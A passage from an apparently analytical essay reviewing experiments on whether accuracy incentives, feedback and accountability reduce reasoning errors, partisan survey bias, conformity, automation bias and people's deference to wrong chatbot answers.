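The evidence on anchoring is more mixed. Yechiam cites a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides of 56 studies in which people saw an arbitrary amount of money before stating a price for a product. The correlation between the amount and the price was 0.31 without incentives, 0.24 when only a randomly chosen item counted for real, and 0.16 when every item did. Enke and colleagues saw no such decline, possibly because people can work out what a product is worth to them by thinking longer, but can't work out the distance to Jupiter that way if they never learned it. The meta-analysis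 also compared different studies, so something other than pay may explain part of its result.

Yechiam also disagrees with the older view that pay increases the quantity of work but not its quality. Camerer and Hogarth cite a meta-analysis in which pay had weak effects on quality, but only six of its 47 studies measured quality. Yechiam cites three later meta-analyses, one covering 146 studies, and none found that pay affected quantity and quality differently.

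Deducting money for wrong answers might work better than adding it for right ones. Yechiam cites a meta-analysis of economic experiments in which people were more productive when they stood to lose money than when they stood to gain it, by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratories and 0.12 in the field. The only study he knows of that used losses with the Cognitive Reflection Test was unpublished. It also found a larger effect for losses than for gains.

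### Political facts and news headlines

In all of these tasks people presumably gave the best answer they had. But people sometimes give answers they don't believe, and money can change those answers without making them think harder. In an experiment Camerer and Hogarth describe, 31% of participants said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought one when they had to pay for it. Camerer and Hogarth suspect that people in unpaid experiments present themselves as they would like to appear, or say what they think will please the researcher.

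Surveys about politics may have the same problem. Supporters of the president's party often give a better account of the economy than opponents do, even when the question has a factual answer. The usual interpretation is that the two sides believe different things, but Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, considered whether people answer to support their side. Pacific Standard's *Democrats and Republicans Are Full of It—and They Know It* quotes their phrase for this motive, "the joy of partisan 'cheerleading'".

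Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) describes the first of two experiments, in which everyone answered the same basic factual questions about politics. One group took an ordinary survey. The other was entered in a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved a respondent's chances of winning. The usual gap between Democrats and Republicans appeared in the ordinary survey and was smaller in the raffle group.

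Bullock and colleagues also paid respondents for saying "don't know". Someone who has no idea whether unemployment rose may guess in her party's favour, and a reward for correct answers alone would not stop her. Small payments for both correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the partisan gap. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the difference in beliefs between the parties' supporters may be "more illusory than real", and that Americans know little about politics but often recognise their own ignorance.

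*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports a similar result from two nationally representative surveys about economic conditions. Some respondents were offered money for accurate answers. Others saw an on-screen appeal that cost nothing and stressed how much accuracy mattered to the researchers. Both significantly reduced partisan differences, each by about half according to an earlier abstract of the paper published by Washington Monthly. The appeal's success suggests that the money mattered less than the message that the researchers wanted facts. According to the same abstract, many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as requests for an opinion unless they are motivated to do otherwise.

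Researchers who paid people to judge whether news headlines were true also found less partisan bias, meaning a weaker tendency to believe headlines that suit one's own side. It was less certain that pay helped people tell true headlines from false ones. In one experiment with more than 900 participants, the average score for this was 2.76 with pay and 2.30 without when the headlines came with a source, and 2.15 and 2.00 when they didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own. Bias can fall without this score improving, because a person who becomes more willing to believe the other side's headlines, true and false alike, is less biased but no better at spotting the false ones.

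### Why paid partisans change their answers

These results have more than one explanation, and what an unpaid answer means depends on which is right. Bullock and colleagues favour the view that pay reveals what people believed all along. If so, unpaid surveys exaggerate disagreement because respondents enjoy supporting their party and lose nothing by being wrong.

This assumes that respondents had a belief to reveal. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, points out that many political scientists think people construct survey answers on the spot. A respondent who has never thought about last year's unemployment rate may answer based on her opinion of the president. If a dollar depends on the answer, she may try to remember the news, or whether friends have found work. In that case, pay has made her think harder and form a new belief. Prior and colleagues allow for both possibilities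 by saying that partisans give convenient answers even when they "have, or could have inferred," less flattering information.

Pay might also lead people to give the answer they think the researcher counts as correct, instead of the one they believe. Suppose a respondent thinks that the government falsifies its unemployment figures. She says in an ordinary survey that unemployment rose. If she is paid for correct answers, she still believes that it rose but says that it fell, because she expects the researchers to mark her against the official figure.

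Economists call a payment rule incentive-compatible if participants earn the most by reporting what they believe. Paying people to match an official statistic meets this condition only for people who trust the statistic. This problem is serious for contested political facts but hardly arises with the price of a ball, where everyone can agree on the answer once they see it.

The on-screen appeal is some evidence against this last explanation, since it came with no payment for matching the researchers' answer. It isn't decisive, because people may want to please a researcher without being paid. Response times could help distinguish the other two explanations, since reporting a belief one already holds should take less time than working out a new one. Researchers could also ask respondents whether they trust the source behind the official answer. The answers alone are consistent with all three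 explanations. In online surveys, paid respondents may also have looked the facts up.

Under any of these explanations, part of the gap could remain. Democrats and Republicans who follow different news can sincerely hold different beliefs, and a bonus gives them no new information. Some people may also interpret the same information differently even when they try to be accurate. If pay removes about half of a partisan gap, the other half could be sincere disagreement, or the bonus could have been too small to outweigh the pleasure people get from cheering for their party.

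### Statements that people have seen before

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have already seen it, even when nothing else supports it. Psychologists call this the truth effect. In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) tested whether the effect persists when money depends on each judgment.

The researchers recruited 321 people on a university campus and showed them 60 statements for 1.5 seconds each, such as "The first windmills were built in Persia." They told participants that half of the statements were true. Participants then judged those 60 statements and 60 new ones as true or false. One group gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, a second group gained or lost 5 cents, and the rest received flat pay. Nobody's bonus could fall below zero.

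Participants called 63% of the repeated statements true, compared with 51% of the new ones. Paid participants spent about 4.3 seconds on each statement, compared with 3.8 for the unpaid group. But repetition influenced them about as much as it did the unpaid group, and they were no more accurate. Participants judged 52.1% of statements correctly with the higher pay, 51.3% with the lower pay and 52.5% with none.

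In one comparison, pay seemed to reduce the effect of repetition slightly. When Speckmann and Unkelbach combined the two paid groups, repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 12.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 without pay. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference was no longer significant when they excluded two people who had answered "false" to everything. Even if the difference is real, about nine-tenths of the effect remained when people were paid.

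The accuracy scores are a limited test of whether payment helps. Guessing at random would give 50%, so participants knew very little about these statements and payment could do little to improve their answers. The influence of repetition is a better test, because people can discount familiarity without knowing anything about the subject. But they would have to realise that familiarity was influencing them and that it was a poor guide here. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their judgments. They also list studies in which the effect persisted when the statements contradicted what people already knew, and when researchers told participants that the information was false.

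Speckmann and Unkelbach suggest that people may regard familiarity as a valid clue that a statement is true. That would be reasonable outside the laboratory if most of what people hear repeatedly is true. A participant who believes this and wants the bonus should rely on familiarity, and a larger bonus gives her no reason to distrust it.

### Effort, skill and belief

Paid participants spent more time on the auditing list, the bat-and-ball problem, the cancer question and the repeated statements, but how much the extra time helped depended on the task. People can search their memory again or check a sum, so lack of effort explains some of the errors in recall and on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Even on that test, most people who would have got a question wrong without payment still got it wrong when offered a month's income. On the abstract base-rate and card tasks, participants seem to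 have lacked the necessary skill, and extra time did not make up for that. With repeated statements, the errors more likely came from participants' beliefs about what counts as evidence.

The political surveys show that people sometimes give answers they don't believe, a possibility the acceptance rule left out. Small payments, and even a polite request, reduced these answers far more than they reduced reasoning errors. A few cents should have a large effect if participants in AI experiments copy wrong answers that they privately doubt. But if an AI's fluent answer convinces them as a familiar statement does, paying them will mostly make them slower.

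## Paying for accuracy when people or simple aids advise

People who work alone can respond to a bonus only by searching their memory or thinking harder, but people with an adviser can also take more notice of the advice. Psychologists studied this with human advisers and simple formulas long before chatbots existed, and in some of their experiments paying people made them defer more to the advice.

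### Agreeing with a wrong group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one participant with six to eight helpers who posed as participants. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line, and the real participant answered next to last. On the critical rounds, all the helpers gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of those rounds. It also cites Bond and Smith's meta-analysis of 44 close replications, in which the average was 25%. In a more recent replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, listed in FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, participants followed the majority on 35.4% of critical rounds.

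Asch's participants had no money at stake, so someone who saw that the others were wrong could agree with them to avoid an awkward moment without losing money. Franzen and Mader tested whether paying for correct answers would change this. They recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern and placed each in a group with five helpers. The group matched ten lines, and the helpers gave the wrong answer on six. All participants received 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and a randomly chosen half also earned one franc for each correct answer.

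Unpaid participants answered an average of 1.97 of the six critical rounds wrong (33%), and paid participants 1.47 (25%). The difference was statistically significant, but based on the reported test statistic, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from less than 0.1 errors to almost one.

When the group was right, almost nobody made a mistake, with or without pay, so the override rate and the accuracy gap lead to the same conclusion in this experiment. Pay raised the share of wrong group answers that people rejected from about 67% to 75% and cut the accuracy gap from about 33 points to 25, so conformity fell by roughly a quarter. Franzen and Mader had no control group that judged the lines alone, so some of the remaining errors may be honest misjudgments. Six of the ten comparisons were fairly difficult, and on two of the critical rounds over 40% of unpaid participants were wrong.

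One franc is also a small incentive to contradict five people in person. Franzen and Mader say that larger sums might reduce the errors further or even eliminate them.

### When the task is hard

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, varied both how much accuracy mattered and how hard the task was. In their main experiment, 90 participants acted as eyewitnesses. They saw a picture of a man and either picked him out of a line-up or described what he had looked like. Two of the researchers' helpers answered first and agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers made the task hard for some participants by showing the pictures very briefly.

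Participants in the high-importance groups could win $20 if they scored in the top 12%, a form of tournament pay. The researchers also told them that the police and courts would use the test. Participants in the low-importance groups had no money at stake and thought that the test was still under development. The experiment therefore shows only the combined effect of money and a serious purpose.

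On the easy task, greater importance cut conformity by about half, to around 15% of critical rounds. On the hard task, it increased conformity from 35% to 51%. Each of the four groups had only about 22 people, and Franzen and Mader suggest that the small sample might explain why the results differed by difficulty. However, Baron and colleagues found the increase on hard tasks again in a second experiment.

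The increase is more surprising because the pay was a tournament. A participant who copies the other two people in the room can at best tie with them, which gives her some reason to disagree when she is unsure. Participants either didn't think of this or cared more about being right.

Pay reduced conformity in Franzen and Mader's experiment, as it did in the easy version of Baron and colleagues' task. Franzen and Mader's task was closer to that easy version, because participants could see the lines for themselves and hardly ever went wrong when the group was right. The two papers are therefore compatible, although Franzen and Mader argue that their result casts doubt on earlier findings that incentives increase conformity. Neither Franzen and Mader nor Asch tested what happens when participants can barely see the answer.

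Other paid experiments, which Franzen and Mader summarise, also point in different directions:

- Bhanot and Williamson asked 391 people online 60 multiple-choice trivia questions and displayed the most popular answer to each. A correct answer earned $0, $1, $2 or $3, chosen at random for each question. Participants agreed with the popular answer more often when there was money at stake.
- Andersson and colleagues found that paying individuals for accuracy made them conform less when predicting stock prices.
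- Bazazi and colleagues found that people conformed more in an estimation task when each was paid for his or her own accuracy than when the group shared the pay.
- Fujita and Mori found that conformity in a version of Asch's task disappeared under individual rewards, but only ten people were in the relevant condition, and some may have noticed the trick behind it.

The trivia experiment most resembles asking an AI, because the other people were not in the room, the answer appeared on a screen, and participants often had no good answer of their own. The most popular answer to a trivia question is also a sensible guess, so it was reasonable to follow it more closely when three dollars were at stake.

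### Why importance can increase conformity

People may go along with a group because they don't want to stand out, which psychologists call normative influence, or because they take the others' answers as evidence, which is called informational influence. In Asch's task the answer was plain to see, so normative influence is the more natural explanation for much of the conformity. When participants have only glimpsed a face and two other witnesses agree on who it was, the witnesses' answers are evidence, at least as far as the participants know.

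Money counteracts the first motive and strengthens the second. The earlier acceptance rule can show this if we replace its effort term with the value a person places on agreeing or disagreeing. In an example with invented numbers, two participants can each earn one franc for a correct answer.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that her own answer is right, as she sees it | 95% | 30% |
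| Chance that the group's answer is right, as she sees it | 5% | 60% |
| Her other motive | Would give up 50 centimes to avoid disagreeing | Would give up 20 centimes to speak her own mind |
| Without pay | Agrees with the group | Gives her own answer |
| With one franc at stake | Gives her own answer | Agrees with the group |

On the easy task, disagreeing with the group raises a participant's expected earnings by 90 centimes, which is more than avoiding embarrassment is worth to her. On the hard task, agreeing raises a participant's expected earnings by 30 centimes, which is more than expressing her own view is worth to her. Payment makes both participants more willing to act on what they think is true. The hard-task participant is wrong about the group because the researchers arranged for it to give wrong answers, which she has no way of knowing.

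Baron and colleagues discuss several possible mechanisms, but the table gives only one. A participant under pressure might also become nervous and see less, or watch the other witnesses more closely because she is trying harder. Rates of conformity don't distinguish between these. Researchers could ask participants to answer again in private. Someone who only wanted to fit in should return to her own answer, while someone who took the group's answer as evidence should keep it.

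Embarrassment led Asch's participants to conform, but people feel less of it when they disagree with an AI's answer on a screen, because nobody else sees the disagreement. They defer mostly because the answer seems to be evidence. If that is right, experiments with AI should resemble the hard eyewitness task more than the line task whenever participants can't easily judge the answer for themselves, and a bonus could increase deference.

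### People usually give advice too little weight

In ordinary advice-taking experiments, people tend to defer too little. *Advice Taking and Decision-Making*, a review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), describes a robust tendency to discount advice in favour of one's own opinion. Most of the experiments use the judge-advisor sequence.

Researchers measure the weight of advice by how far a person moves toward it. If she first guesses that a bridge opened in 1900, her adviser says 1940 and she settles on 1912, she has moved 12 of the 40 years, a weight of 30%, which is fairly typical. One explanation in the review for why people give advice less weight than their own opinion is that they know the reasons behind their opinion but not those behind the adviser's.

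How much accuracy a judge loses by giving advice too little weight depends on the adviser. Suppose the judge's and adviser's estimates are equally accurate on average and their errors are independent. The best weight on the advice is then 50%, which halves the average squared error compared with ignoring the advice, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A weight of 30% reduces it by 42%, so the judge loses little. But if the adviser's typical error is half the size of the judge's, the best weight is 80%, which cuts the judge's average squared error by four fifths. A weight of 30% cuts it only by about half.

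A participant who gives advice too little weight should therefore defer more once she cares more about accuracy, provided she realises that she has been too stubborn. In these experiments, keeping one's first estimate takes no more effort than changing it, and is often less accurate. This matters for the objection about unmotivated participants, which assumes that people defer out of laziness and would judge more independently if they took more care. A bonus that got people to weight advice perfectly would improve their average score, but it would also move them further towards the adviser's answer when the adviser was badly wrong.

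Paying for advice affects people differently from being paid for accuracy. Gino (2008), in *Do We Listen to Advice Just Because We Paid for It?*, found that people gave more weight to advice they had bought than to free advice of the same quality. The price should affect whether someone consults an adviser. After she has paid, only the quality of the advice should affect how much weight she gives it, because the money is gone whatever she answers. Gino interprets the result as the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to stick with something because one has already spent money on it.

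Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004), in *Improving Judgement with Prepaid Expert Advice*, studied novices who paid experts in advance, and also found that payment increased the use of advice. The extra weight was useful because the experts knew more than the novices. The same tendency would do harm if the adviser were bad, and the person would also have lost the fee.

### Abandoning a rule that works

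In the honours experiment from the previous section, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986, *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*) gave participants a simple rule that predicted honours from students' grades and was right about 70% of the time. Participants who could earn money for correct predictions used the rule less and were slightly less accurate than those who could not.

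A person who wants every bonus might try to improve on a rule that is right 70% of the time by spotting the three or so cases in ten where it fails. When there are two possible answers, overriding the rule helps only if the rule is wrong, so she gains if it is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks out. Overall, it is wrong in 30% of cases. If she can't tell the cases apart and overrides the rule on six predictions out of 20, she can expect to get 11.6 right, compared with 14 if she always follows it.

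An unpaid participant has less reason to look for exceptions to the rule. She uses it because it is available, and this happens to be the best thing to do. To an observer, she would seem to be deferring uncritically, which is what an accuracy incentive is supposed to prevent.

People who know more about a subject may be even more tempted to depart from a helpful rule. In a second experiment, Arkes and colleagues asked people to pick the winners of baseball awards and again gave them such a rule. Those who knew a lot about baseball used it less than those with moderate knowledge, were more confident, and got fewer answers right. Presumably their knowledge helped them think of exceptions to the rule and find better-sounding reasons to trust those exceptions.

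Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found a related pattern among auditors who predicted companies' bond ratings from financial figures. Some had a mechanical aid that suggested a rating. Ashton also varied three kinds of pressure: money for good performance, feedback on results, and having to justify one's predictions. Pressure improved the predictions of auditors who had no aid, but not of those who had one. These effects, which the paper's subtitle calls "paradoxical", are less so if we consider what auditors could do with the extra effort. Those without an aid could only study the figures more carefully, while those with one could also second-guess a suggestion that was usually better than their own.

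Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) list Ashton's paper among several accounting experiments that together give mixed evidence on whether incentives help. Accounting researchers have tended to worry that people rely too little on decision aids. *The paradoxical effects of feedback and reward on decision performance* (2009) notes that earlier work often reported difficulty getting people to accept and rely on these aids.

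When paid for accuracy, the trivia players chose the popular answer more often, and the people predicting honours relied less on the formula. Both groups seem to have done what they thought would earn the bonus. The trivia players thought the crowd probably knew better than they did, while those who abandoned the formula trusted their own judgement more. So pay pushes people towards whatever they believe is right, and whether they defer more or less depends on what they already think of the adviser.

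The average rate of deference can hide a large effect of pay. Suppose half the participants in an AI experiment trust the system more than their own judgment and half trust it less. A bonus makes the first half follow it ten percentage points more often and the second half ten points less often. The average doesn't change, so a researcher who looks only at that would conclude that pay makes no difference. Asking participants at the start how accurate they expect the AI and themselves to be would reveal the two groups.

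### Accountability and automated aids

Researchers who study pilots have tried accountability more often than money. Accountable people expect to have to explain their decisions to someone. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes accountability as being prepared to account for what one did, as distinct from having a duty to do it. A piece rate rewards only the result, but someone who has to justify her decision may also care whether she checked, even if her answer is right.

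A flight simulation shows what accountability would have to correct. In *Automation*, Skitka recruited 80 students, who took part for course credit. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

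The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, against 0.18 for students who worked without it. Skitka calls these omission errors. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it on an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student made none of these commission errors. Still, students with the aid got more of the 100 events right overall (88.7 against 83.7).

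These students underestimated the aid, thinking it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They also had perfect information from gauges on the same screen. Their difficulty was probably attention, since tracking the target kept them busy throughout. Raising the stakes should help here, because a quick look at a gauge shows whether the aid is right.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They attribute the omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They attribute the commission errors partly to people failing to look at the other information and partly to people believing that the aid's judgment is superior. Of these two causes of commission errors, effort alone should reduce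 only the failure to look.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more identification errors with the less reliable aid, but not if they were accountable. Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability with automation, including this one. In his own experiment, 40 people played a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest thought that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with the partner, but telling people that nothing is being recorded may itself lower their effort, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the interview.

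The results for professional pilots are weaker. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report that students and pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But in Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias*, experimentally making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who feel accountable may just be more careful. Professionals may also feel accountable for a flight already, in which case an experimenter's instructions add little.

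Accountability can also encourage deference. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. An employee who knows that her manager trusts the software can more easily justify following it than overriding it and being wrong.

Kupfer and Prassl (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared two kinds of message to people who used an AI system to select job applicants. Telling them about the errors the system could make led them to check its output more, but telling them about their responsibility for the decision did not.

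## Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot

Chatbots answer in fluent sentences and give reasons, which may make their mistakes harder to doubt than mistaken prompts in a flight simulator. Shaw and Nave tested how people use a chatbot on reasoning puzzles, and whether money and feedback together make them more careful. They posted the results as a preprint in January 2026. In November, Shaw's staff page at the Wharton School still listed the paper without naming a journal.

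Participants were given seven reworded puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind. In the first study, 359 people came to a university laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest had ChatGPT on the page and could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer to some puzzles, and it briefly explained every answer. Participants with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. A second study, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy but hardly changed how closely people's answers followed the chatbot's. Among people who used it at least twice, accuracy was 59 to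 60 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, with or without the limit.

### Adding a bonus and feedback

The third study tested the objection about unmotivated participants. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people on Prolific and gave all of them the chatbot for six of the seven puzzles. The remaining puzzle, at a random point in the series, came without it and served as the no-AI baseline. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The control group received neither the bonus nor the feedback. (The preprint's description of the method puts 238 people in the treated group and 212 in the control group, but its later averages and trial counts fit only if the two numbers are swapped.)

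| | Control | Pay and feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no AI | 42.4% | 64.2% | +21.8 points |
| Correct, AI right | 68.5% | 81.0% | +12.5 points |
| Correct, AI wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% | +14.8 points |
| Right advice followed, where participants asked | 87.6% | 92.2% | +4.6 points |
| Override rate, where participants asked | 20.0% | 42.3% | +22.3 points |
| Accuracy gap | 37.8 points | 35.5 points | −2.3 points |
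| Shortfall from the no-AI puzzle, AI wrong | 11.7 points | 18.7 points | +7.0 points |

The treatment worked well as measured by the override rate. Treated participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They did not become suspicious of everything it told them, since they rejected only 7.8% of its right answers, compared with 12.4% in the control group. The difference between the control group's two rates was small enough that it could be due to chance, so whether the chatbot was right had little to do with whether those participants took its answer.

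The accuracy gap, however, barely changed, and Shaw and Nave found no significant difference between the groups in how much accuracy depended on the chatbot. Going by their standard errors, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about five. The estimated gap fell slightly in percentage points but rose slightly when measured in odds. The odds of a correct answer were 4.9 times higher with right advice than with wrong advice in the control group, and 5.1 times higher in the treated group.

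The override rate could double without much effect on the gap because it counts only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, while the gap counts all of them. Participants who used the chatbot at most once also improved with the treatment, from 44.7% correct to 64.6%, whether the chatbot would have given a right or wrong answer. Those who did ask followed its right answers more often. These two changes raised accuracy on the right-advice puzzles almost as much as the extra overrides raised it on the wrong-advice puzzles. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the gap fell somewhat more, from about 50 points to about 44.

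The least encouraging result comes from the comparison with the puzzle people solved without the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, control participants did 11.7 points worse than on that puzzle, and treated participants did 18.7 points worse. Treated participants had more right answers to lose, because they did better without the chatbot. As a share of the right answers they would have given alone, the loss was nearly the same, at 28% for control participants and 29% for treated participants. These figures are imprecise because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, and the seven-point difference between the groups could easily be chance. But there is no sign that the treatment protected people from wrong advice any better than it helped them in general.

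Treated participants got 45.5% right even when the chatbot was wrong. Compared with the 42.4% that *untreated* participants got right without AI, this harm would seem to have disappeared.

Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce surrender to the faulty chatbot, and also that surrender persists. The first conclusion appears in the title of their chart of overrides, and the second in the title of the next chart, which plots accuracy.

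### What the money contributed

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw describes the treatment simply as paying people more for correct answers. But everyone who got the bonus also got feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback.

In the acceptance rule, money should make effort more worthwhile, while feedback should change what people believe about the chatbot and themselves. People who copied a wrong answer learn from feedback that the chatbot makes mistakes, and those who trusted a wrong first hunch learn that these puzzles contain traps, which should help them on the next puzzle even without a chatbot.

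The size of the improvement without the chatbot suggests that feedback caused much of it. In Enke and colleagues' experiment, raising the bonus from $1.30 to $130 improved scores on similar puzzles by 10 points. Here, 20 cents, a lottery entry and feedback raised scores by 22 points. It would be surprising if 20 cents had improved scores more than $130 did, but the comparison is only a hint because the participants and puzzles differed.

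Separating the effects of pay and feedback would take one group that gets only pay and another that gets only feedback. Researchers can vary feedback by itself, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) did by assigning it at random among 420 students.

Participants who received both the bonus and feedback still followed 58% of the wrong answers they got when they consulted the chatbot. Unless the feedback weakened the effect of the bonus, the bonus alone would probably have left at least as much deference. This counts against the claim that any accuracy incentive eliminates deference.

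The experiment is weaker evidence against the claim that a larger payment would stop people deferring to the chatbot. Participants stood to earn 20 cents a puzzle plus whatever a lottery entry was worth, with no deduction for errors. Suppose a participant would get 64% right alone and would give up 4 cents to avoid the effort, as in the earlier examples. Leaving the lottery aside, avoiding the effort is worth a fifth of the 20 cents to her, so she accepts answers from any AI she thinks is right at least 44% of the time. This chatbot was right about half the time, so she could have known its exact error rate, cared about the money and still copied its answers. If each puzzle paid a dollar, her threshold would be 60% and she would solve the puzzles herself.

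The override rates cover only people who chose to ask, so they may also have risen because pay and feedback changed who opened the chat, or why. For example, some users might solve the puzzle first and open the chat to compare, rejecting 80% of its wrong answers, while others ask because they want an answer and reject 10%. If the first group makes one in seven consultations, the override rate is 20%. If pay and feedback led that group to consult more often, so that it made 46% of consultations, the rate would be 42%, even though nobody had become more critical of wrong advice.

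This case is extreme, and some participants probably did become more critical, but it shows why the size of the improvement in overrides is uncertain. Accuracy over all the puzzles, by contrast, is a fair comparison between randomly assigned groups. The fall in the gap from 50 points to 44 calls for the same caution as the overrides, because Shaw and Nave sorted people into users and non-users by what they did during the experiment.

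### Surrender or reasonable trust

Shaw and Nave interpret their results with a theory that adds AI, as "System 3", to fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). They define cognitive surrender as a tendency to "defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to the AI's output, and contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning. For example, someone who sets up a problem and uses a calculator for the sums is offloading, while someone who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot and copies the answer without checking it has surrendered.

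Much of the evidence for surrender comes from puzzles the chatbot got wrong, where participants did worse than people working alone. Some gave up right answers they would otherwise have reached. Higher accuracy when the chatbot was right is weaker evidence because, as Nave points out on The Capitol Forum's call, good advice should improve accuracy however people use it. Shaw says on the same call that participants needed only a "little bit of verification" to find out whether the chatbot was right.

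In the first study, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77.0% versus 65.3% on average), although about half of what it told them was wrong. In the third study, participants rated their confidence in each answer, and they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been set to be right or wrong. Pay and feedback did not reliably change this.

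There is also a good case that the participants behaved sensibly. People in the first study solved 46% of the puzzles alone, while the chatbot was right about half the time. Anyone who couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would have lost nothing by copying all of them. Participants with the chatbot averaged about 51% over the two kinds of puzzle, so access to it slightly raised their scores. The control group in the third study gained more, solving 49.6% with the chatbot and 42.4% without it. Only the treated group, who solved 64.2% alone and 63.3% with the chatbot, got no benefit. Nave himself says "it makes sense to surrender to" the AI when it is right, as it often is.

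The high rate of following also overstates the influence of the wrong advice. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, which many people would have given anyway. A participant who thinks the ball costs 10 cents, asks the chatbot and gets the same answer counts as having followed it. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the advice's influence. In the first study, access to the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points on puzzles where its advice was wrong, and people opened the chat on 52.8% of those puzzles. If access made no difference when they left the chat closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they opened it. That is a large effect, but only about a third of the 80% rate of following.

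Following an answer also doesn't show how much a participant thought first. Shaw and Nave count every followed wrong answer as surrender, and every wrong answer that a participant replaced with the right one as offloading. With pay and feedback, 57.9% of the wrong answers participants got by consulting the chatbot ended in surrender by this measure, 37.1% in offloading and the rest in a different mistake. But a participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and failed to spot the flaw also counts as surrendering. Other researchers have applied the label to new settings by similar reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), for instance, interprets a decline in what students retained from maths problems as surrender to generative AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls surrender only a "plausible" consequence of presenting AI systems as competent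 agents.

Differences between participants suggest that people followed the chatbot's answers for several reasons. Across the three studies, Shaw and Nave looked at the puzzles on which participants asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer. Participants with one standard deviation more trust in AI had about four times the odds of accepting the wrong answer rather than finding the right one themselves. Those odds were roughly half as large for participants who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of thinking, and more than 60% lower for those who scored one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. These traits correspond loosely to belief, effort and skill, the three sources of deference in the acceptance rule. These are only correlations, but if belief and skill matter this much, money can't be expected to remove all of the deference.

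Shaw and Nave argue that the feedback helps to distinguish surrender from ordinary trust. People who defer because they think the chatbot is accurate should defer less once they see it fail, so the deference that remained looks like something else. But six puzzles may be too few to change a reasonable person's trust. Suppose a participant starts out as confident in the chatbot as if she had seen it get nine out of ten answers right. She then consults it on all six puzzles and finds that it was wrong on three. Its record is now 12 out of 16, or 75%, which is still better than the 64% that treated participants managed alone. She can reasonably go on trusting it more than herself, though she should still check an answer when a moment's arithmetic would expose the mistake, as it usually would with these puzzles.

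## Wrong AI answers and the option to say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's bonus scheme had no penalty for wrong answers, so participants who doubted the chatbot but had no answer of their own might as well copy it. Marcoccia and colleagues removed that reason for copying in their experiments on film details. Participants could decline any question, and in the paid groups declining was worth more than a wrong answer. Their July 2026 paper covers five experiments with 3,132 people. It had not yet passed peer review when Capraro discussed it in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*.

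### Six questions about films

All five experiments used the same six questions about small visual details. The AI nearly always got them wrong, presumably because people seldom write such details down, so a language model has little text to learn them from. The model was StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, though participants never saw its name. It answered live in the first experiment. In the other four, participants saw an answer drawn at random from three it had given to the same question in the first.

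| Question | The AI's three recorded answers | Answers the researchers accepted |
|---|---|---|
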